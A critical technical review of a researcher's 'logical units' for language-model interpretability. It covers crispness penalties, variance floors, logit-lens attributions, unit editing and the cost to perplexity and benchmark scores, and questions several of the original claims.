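The sparsity term is lowest when an operand is 0. The crispness term is zero at both 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5, so it favours values near either end equally. The sparsity term has an effect only because the sigmoid bounds the operands. An ordinary network could lower the penalty without changing what it computes by halving its activations and doubling its write vectors.

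To see what the penalties achieve, Oskin records each operand's values on held-out text. An operand is crisp if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. It is selective if it is crisp and its variance is at least 0.003, and constant if its variance is lower. The remaining operands are fuzzy, meaning that they vary but at most half of their values lie that close to 0 or 1. An operand that is 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of p(1 − p), so it can count as selective even if it is 1 on little more than 0.3 percent of tokens. The definition does not require those tokens to have anything in common.

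The table gives percentages for the feed-forward operands in models where a quarter or half of the units are logical.

| Logical units | Penalties on operands | Values near 0 or 1 | Values above 0.9 | Selective operands | Constant operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 50 | 0.9 | 1 | 58 |
| 25% | Both | 95 | 3.5 | 13 | 85 |
| 25% | Crispness only | 91 | 32.7 | 25 | 70 |
| 50% | None | 50 | 0.6 | 0 | 52 |
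| 50% | Both | 86 | 1.9 | 15 | 73 |
| 50% | Crispness only | 81 | 17.5 | 11 | 69 |

The penalties have to act on A and B themselves. A sparsity penalty on the products left the operands almost as they were.

Oskin prefers crispness alone because it leaves far more values above 0.9, which he takes as a sign that the operands are alive. But an operand stuck at 1 also produces such values. At best, a quarter of the operands were selective. In the model with 25 percent logical units, only 30 percent of operands are selective or fuzzy, so at least some of the 32.7 percent of values above 0.9 must come from operands that never change.

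### How crispness produces dead operands

The fault is worse in other configurations. When Oskin applied the crispness penalty to the feed-forward operands of a model that also had logical units in its attention heads, only 2 percent of the operands ended up selective, and most became constants. The model also did worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with a perplexity of 240 compared with 153 without the penalty on those operands.

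A short calculation shows what the penalty overlooks. Let m be an operand's mean and var its variance. The average of v² is m² + var, so

E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²] = m − (m² + var) = m(1 − m) − var

The penalty gives the same score to a useful detector and an operand that never changes. If an operand is 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest, m(1 − m) and var are both 0.25, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for an operand that is 0 on every token, because both terms are zero.

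For a given mean, a higher variance lowers the penalty, so the identity does not support Oskin's description of the penalty as "a variance-minimizer in disguise". The drift towards constants has to come from how training proceeds. The penalty pushes each value towards the nearer end of the range, so an operand whose values lie between 0.1 and 0.4 moves towards 0 on every token unless the language loss counteracts this. Near 0, the sigmoid is nearly flat, and the training signal is too weak to make the operand vary again quickly.

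The remedy is a variance floor, a further term that charges an operand for varying too little:

floor = 0.003 × average over operands of ReLU(1 − var/0.003)

An operand with a variance of 0.001 gets a penalty of 0.67 before the multiplier, and one with a variance of 0.003 or more gets none. The floor has to act from the first training step because it is better at preventing operands from dying than at reviving dead ones. With the floor, the share of selective feed-forward operands rose from 2 to 25 percent, perplexity on held-out text fell from 23.2 to 20.1, and LAMBADA perplexity fell from 240 to 144.

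### From 25 to 78 percent

The floor alone therefore only matched the best earlier result. The share reached 78 percent when Oskin also let each unit learn how logical to be. A learned number α between 0 and 1 mixes the unit's logical output with an ordinary GELU activation computed from the same reading:

output = α × (logical output) + (1 − α) × GELU(reading)

A further penalty makes the GELU part costly. In the resulting model, half of the attention operands were selective as well.

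The 78 percent figure should be read with caution because the training objective uses the same variance threshold that defines a selective operand. Typical operands settled only slightly above that threshold, and the percentage could change by tens of points between saved versions of a model. The share of values near 0 or 1 is more stable, and at about 90 percent it was no higher than in the earlier model with 25 percent selective operands. So the improvement is that more operands vary enough to count as selective.

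The learned mixture also weakens the claim that these units follow a logical rule. The average α was 0.81, and only a fifth of the units had an α above 0.9. GELU has no upper limit, so with α at 0.81 and a reading of 10, the GELU part contributes 1.9, while the logical part can contribute at most 0.81. A very strong A can therefore make up for a missing B, which is the fault that bounding the operands was supposed to remove.

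### Reading the word "worst"

The main example in *Legible-by-Construction* uses a model trained with the crispness penalty alone. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicts "worst" with probability 0.83. Oskin used direct logit attribution to find the units that contributed most to this prediction, and named each by the tokens its write vector promotes. He then did much the same for an ordinary GELU model, which also predicts "worst".

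| Model | Layer | Rule and operands | Tokens promoted | Rank of "worst" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 11 | Determiner and not determiner | Superlatives such as "most", "greatest", "best" | 9 |
| Built | 8 | Conjunction and negation | "not", "instead", "less" | 39 |
| GELU | 10 | Unknown | "best", "worst", "first" | 2 |
| GELU | 11 | Unknown | "hell", "dead", "crime" | Not given |

Oskin reads the built model's prediction as the intersection of superlatives and negation. He describes three quarters of the attribution as legible, but this figure counts everything that passed through an attention head or a logical unit, whether or not anyone could name it. Two of the six largest contributors ranked the word "worst" below 1,000th. The attention heads mattered little here, since none contributed more than 0.77 to the logit, compared with 2.14 from the feed-forward side.

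The GELU model weakens the case that logical units made this reading possible. It also has a superlative component and a negative one, and "worst" ranks higher on its superlative list. The comparison isn't exact, because attribution for the GELU model is by whole feed-forward blocks. In both models the output names come from the logit lens. The built model adds a known rule and two operands for each unit, so its advantage depends on whether those help explain the output.

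### Does the reading explain the prediction?

An intersection requires both conditions, but the writes of two units add up in the logits. Suppose the superlative unit adds 2 to "best" and "worst", and the negation unit adds 1 to "worst" and "not". "Worst" gains 3 and ranks first, as it would under an intersection. If the superlative unit added 4 to "best" instead, "best" would rank first without any support from the negation unit. The logical rule applies to A and B inside each unit, not to how two units combine. Oskin reports the rank of "worst" on each unit's list, but not its rank when the two writes are added.

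The operands don't explain the outputs well either. Oskin says he does not understand why "determiner and not determiner" should promote superlatives. A may respond to "the" and B to words such as "a" or "my", since English superlatives usually follow "the". This rule would make sense after "it was the", but it would need a test with different determiners. The negation unit is easier to follow because one of its operands is a negation detector. But the prompt contains no negation word, so that operand must have responded to something else.

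Memorisation could also explain the whole prediction more simply, because the sentence is the opening of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and people quote it all over the web. An unfamiliar sentence with the same structure would better test whether the model combines a superlative with an opposite.

Oskin reports no intervention on the two units. He does not report removing them to see whether the model still predicts "worst", or switching each operand on and off in all four combinations, which is the most direct test for a composed operation. He leaves editing a negation unit to future work. The reading is therefore a plausible account of what the units wrote, but there is no evidence yet that the prediction depends on them.

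Oskin returned to the same prompt with the model that has 78 percent selective operands, this time using the tuned lens. Layer 5 now seemed to promote "opposite", and "worst" first appeared at layer 3, six layers earlier than with the ordinary logit lens. But "worst" is only fifth on the layer 3 list, after words such as "confusion" and "highlight". For each write, he also displayed the prompt position that looked most relevant to the task, which makes it easier to find a relevant word. He did not test this reading with an intervention either.

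Oskin did intervene on the logical units in general. Setting a single unit's "A and B" output to zero typically barely changed the loss, while setting all of them to zero raised it by 0.65 nats. The small individual effect could mean that many units are copies of one another, or that each computation is spread over many units. To find out which, Oskin removed all the "A and B" outputs in a layer and put back a limited number of independent patterns. In the first layer, four patterns restored 95 percent of the effect, so its units are mostly copies. In layers 9 and 10, restoring that much took about 256 patterns.

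Looking for the most active units doesn't solve this problem. In layer 10, the pattern with the most variance restored only 3.7 percent of the effect. Simple features are an exception. One unit in that layer detects line breaks perfectly, and another detects digits about as well as the whole set of units. No single unit reproduced the more abstract patterns, and many of those patterns favoured no particular token.

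### Crisp firing and coherent triggers

The two July papers seem to disagree about which side of a unit is easier to read. According to *Legible-by-Construction*, the contexts that activate a unit are mixed, while the tokens it promotes form a clean category. The later paper finds that detection is cleaner than naming. Oskin reports that 78 percent of feed-forward operands are selective, but only 38.7 percent of the units write something that the logit lens decodes into a recognisable category. The share rises to 65.3 percent if decoding by either the logit lens or the tuned lens counts.

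Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "clean". An operand could be exactly 1 on "tea", "Ohio" and "seven", and 0 on everything else. It counts as selective because its value is always 0 or 1 and depends on the input, but a person would call it mixed because its triggers are unrelated. The 78 percent figure measures how operands fire, whereas the earlier remark is about whether their triggers are related, so both can be true of the same operand. Neither paper counts the feed-forward operands whose triggers are related.

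Some operators have readable triggers. In the last layer of a model trained with the crispness penalty alone, Oskin found one that fires on "less", "more" and "faster", one for "not" and "nothing", and one for "had", "has" and "have". These were among the most active units, so they don't show what a typical unit is like. Some outputs are also hard to read. Even with a choice of two lenses, about a third of the units fit no category, and in the last layer only about 10 percent could be decoded. Oskin thinks the units there make fine adjustments across many tokens.

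A later measurement gives better evidence that the second operand carries meaning. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin took the 40 tokens that most strongly drove A in each unit and split them by whether B was high or low. Tokens within each half were 31 percent more similar to one another than tokens in the unsplit set were, while random splits made almost no difference. B therefore divides A's triggers meaningfully, although a person might not have a word for the division.

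### Editing a built unit

If a unit has a narrow function, changing it should disturb little else. Oskin tested this by adding a multiple of a token's vector to one unit's write vector, so that the unit promotes that token whenever it fires. He then measured how much the model's predictions changed at positions where the unit does not fire. In layers 6 to 8, for edits with the same intended effect, these side effects were 184 times smaller for built units than for GELU neurons. They were 52 times smaller in the last three layers, but only 1.4 times smaller in the first three.

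The large ratios partly reflect how the units behave when they are off. A bounded unit can stay very close to zero, so its edited write vector adds almost nothing when the unit is off, whereas a GELU neuron often has a small negative activation. Averaged over all positions, the changes were 0.019 for built units and 0.026 for GELU neurons. Edits to built units therefore acted mostly at the intended positions, but their overall effect on the model was not much smaller.

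Readability did not predict which units were good places to edit. Units that fired crisply had smaller side effects (a rank correlation of −0.56), but units whose outputs decoded to a nameable category tended to have larger ones (0.48).

Oskin also installed a conjunction in a single unit in layer 6. He set A to respond to contexts with "king" and B to contexts with "France". Their product reached 0.35 when both words were present and was exactly zero when only one or neither was. This test covers all four combinations, unlike the "worst" example, though he supplied the operands himself. He concluded that an ordinary neuron could not do the same because it has only one reading.

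Oskin's September paper shows otherwise. An ordinary neuron can add two readings and subtract a threshold, as the "A and B" neuron in an earlier section did with its raised threshold. Oskin tried to make models promote a chosen word at one token only if another token had occurred within the previous 48. He added an attention head to carry the information forward. To pass, an edit had to bring the word into the top ten when the condition was met, keep it out otherwise, and raise the loss by no more than 10 percent. Logical units passed on 31 of 90 attempts and GELU neurons on 28, but the GELU neurons distinguished more sharply between the two cases.

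The extra operand helped somewhat within the logical model. When he replaced the pair with one reading and a threshold, 18 of 90 attempts passed, and when he held B permanently open, 8 passed. B mainly helped confine the edit to the intended positions.

### Making units less alike

Copies make editing harder, because changing one concept means changing every unit that carries it. Oskin therefore trained more models with a decorrelation penalty. The penalty is the average squared correlation over all pairs of operands in a layer, measured across the tokens of a batch. At its strongest setting, it reduced the average absolute correlation from 0.51 to 0.016. Perplexity and LAMBADA results did not get worse.

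The penalty made units easier to edit one at a time, but not easier to name. On average, the number of later units that read a given concept fell from 21 to 1.4. Moving a concept in the original model required editing a group of typically 562 units, while in the new model it could be done by editing one. But the description of a unit's input grew from about 2 elements to 15, because units no longer shared ready-made parts, and the share of selective operands fell from 79 to 62 percent.

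Oskin illustrates the benefit with "The cat is much bigger", after which the decorrelated model predicts "than". A feed-forward unit that fires on "longer" and "more" adds 2.9 to the logit for "than", an attention head that reads "bigger" also adds 2.9, and a unit that fires on "more", "less" and "weaker" adds 1.9. These three components contributed the most on every comparative prompt he tried. This is a better example than "worst" because the triggers and outputs fit the predicted word and the pattern recurs in new sentences. However, it still rests on attribution alone, and for predictions such as "not" or "be" the attribution was spread over hundreds of components.

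By Oskin's count, about 15 components effectively account for the prediction of "than" in this model, compared with about 1,200 in an ordinary model. The difference is much smaller in his September paper, which compares typical predictions and lets positive and negative contributions cancel. There, it took 53 components to account for 90 percent of a prediction in the GELU model and 36 in a fully logical model without the decorrelation penalty.

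### The cost in quality

Oskin trained two models with logical units and the crispness penalty for a second pass through the data and compared them with the ordinary model:

| | Ordinary model | 25% logical | 50% logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA accuracy, one pass | 25.4% | 24.7% | 26.1% |
| LAMBADA accuracy, two passes | 27.5% | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| LAMBADA perplexity, one pass | 109.4 | 115.7 | 109.9 |
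| LAMBADA perplexity, two passes | 78.1 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| BLiMP accuracy, one pass | 80.7% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| BLiMP accuracy, two passes | 82.3% | 80.9% | 79.3% |

His description of the results as parity is fair after one pass, but he also applies it after two, when the ordinary model leads on every measure and the built models' LAMBADA perplexity is 21 to 26 percent higher. Each figure comes from a single run, but the June model also fell further behind on BLiMP in its second pass, so the built models may benefit less than the ordinary model from more training.

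The model with 78 percent selective operands had a LAMBADA accuracy of 23.2 percent and a perplexity of 143 after one pass. Its accuracy was below that of all five successful ordinary runs in the September paper, which ranged from 24.8 to 27.4 percent. Its BLiMP score, 80.9 percent, was about the same as the ordinary model's.

### Whether the logic is what helps

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin asked whether a simpler change would make units just as readable. He trained models with GELU, ReLU, sigmoid and softplus neurons, and one in which every feed-forward unit is logical. (Softplus is a smooth function that always rises, like sigmoid, but has no upper limit.) The logical model relied on the extra training objective already mentioned, which keeps the first six layers' would-be predictions at right angles to the final prediction and aligns the last six layers' with it.

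The table compares the five types. "Drivers recovered" is the share of a unit's eight strongest driving tokens that Oskin could identify from its read vector, using the layer-specific token table. For logical units, it refers to operand A. The last two columns show how often he could install a new association in one unit.

| Unit | LAMBADA accuracy | Drivers recovered | Components for 90% of a prediction | Components that suffice | Facts installed, plain edit | Facts installed, best repair |
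|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 24.8–27.4% | 34–38% | 53 | 8 | 25% | 75% |
| Sigmoid | 24.3–27.4% | 67–71% | 34 | 12 | 1% | 33% |
| Softplus | 22.4–26.9% | 71–75% | 36 | 10 | 0% | 27% |
| ReLU | 20.8–21.9% | 76–80% | 32 | 13 | 1% | 36% |
| Logical | 23.4–27.4% | 69–72% | 36 | 21 | 0% | 33% |

The sigmoid, softplus and logical units are about equally readable, and roughly twice as readable as GELU neurons. Their advantage grows for longer lists. When Oskin asked for the top 256 of 512 tokens, agreement after correction for chance was about 82 percent for all three and below zero for GELU. The sigmoid model's score is as high as the agreement between two separate measurements of the true drivers, so the method has no room left to improve on that model.

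This suggests that the inputs became readable because the activation functions always rise, not because the units compute "A and B" or "A and not B". Oskin draws the same conclusion. This fits the earlier test in which GELU, unlike functions that always rise, reversed the order of many inputs. The logical form still gives each unit a known rule, but it makes the operands no easier to identify than a plain sigmoid would.

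ReLU never reverses the order either, but it turns every negative input into zero. Its units had the most readable drivers and responded to fewer tokens, about 2.5 each compared with 5 to 7 for sigmoid units. The ReLU model's perplexity was also about 10 percent worse than the others', so its units seem to be more readable partly because they do less.

Circuit size favours the readable models less clearly than their drivers do. The readable models needed fewer components than the GELU model to account for 90 percent of a prediction. But they needed more to reproduce a prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero, with 21 in the logical model and 8 in the GELU model. The models with new activation functions also put bounds on the values their attention heads carry, which the GELU model does not, so the activation function may not be the only cause of these differences.

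The clearest drawback of readable inputs is the difficulty of teaching a single unit a new fact. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its reading is zero, so a unit that should promote a word after one particular token promotes it at half strength nearly everywhere. The new token activated the sigmoid unit only about twice as strongly as other tokens did, compared with 60 times as strongly for a GELU neuron.

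Giving a GELU neuron a threshold raised the success rate of edits from 25 to 75 percent. Below the threshold, the neuron's output is slightly negative, so the edit makes the word slightly less likely where it doesn't belong. For the other neuron types, whose outputs can't go below zero, Oskin also had to adjust the write vectors of other units in the layer to cancel unwanted output. Those edits then succeeded 27 to 36 percent of the time.

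Strengthening a word in a unit that already works was easier in the readable models. Across the strengths tested, edits to GELU neurons raised the target's logit by at most 3.9, and stronger edits only did more damage. The largest increases were between 6.3 and 9.3 for sigmoid and softplus units, and between 10.1 and 14.3 for logical units.
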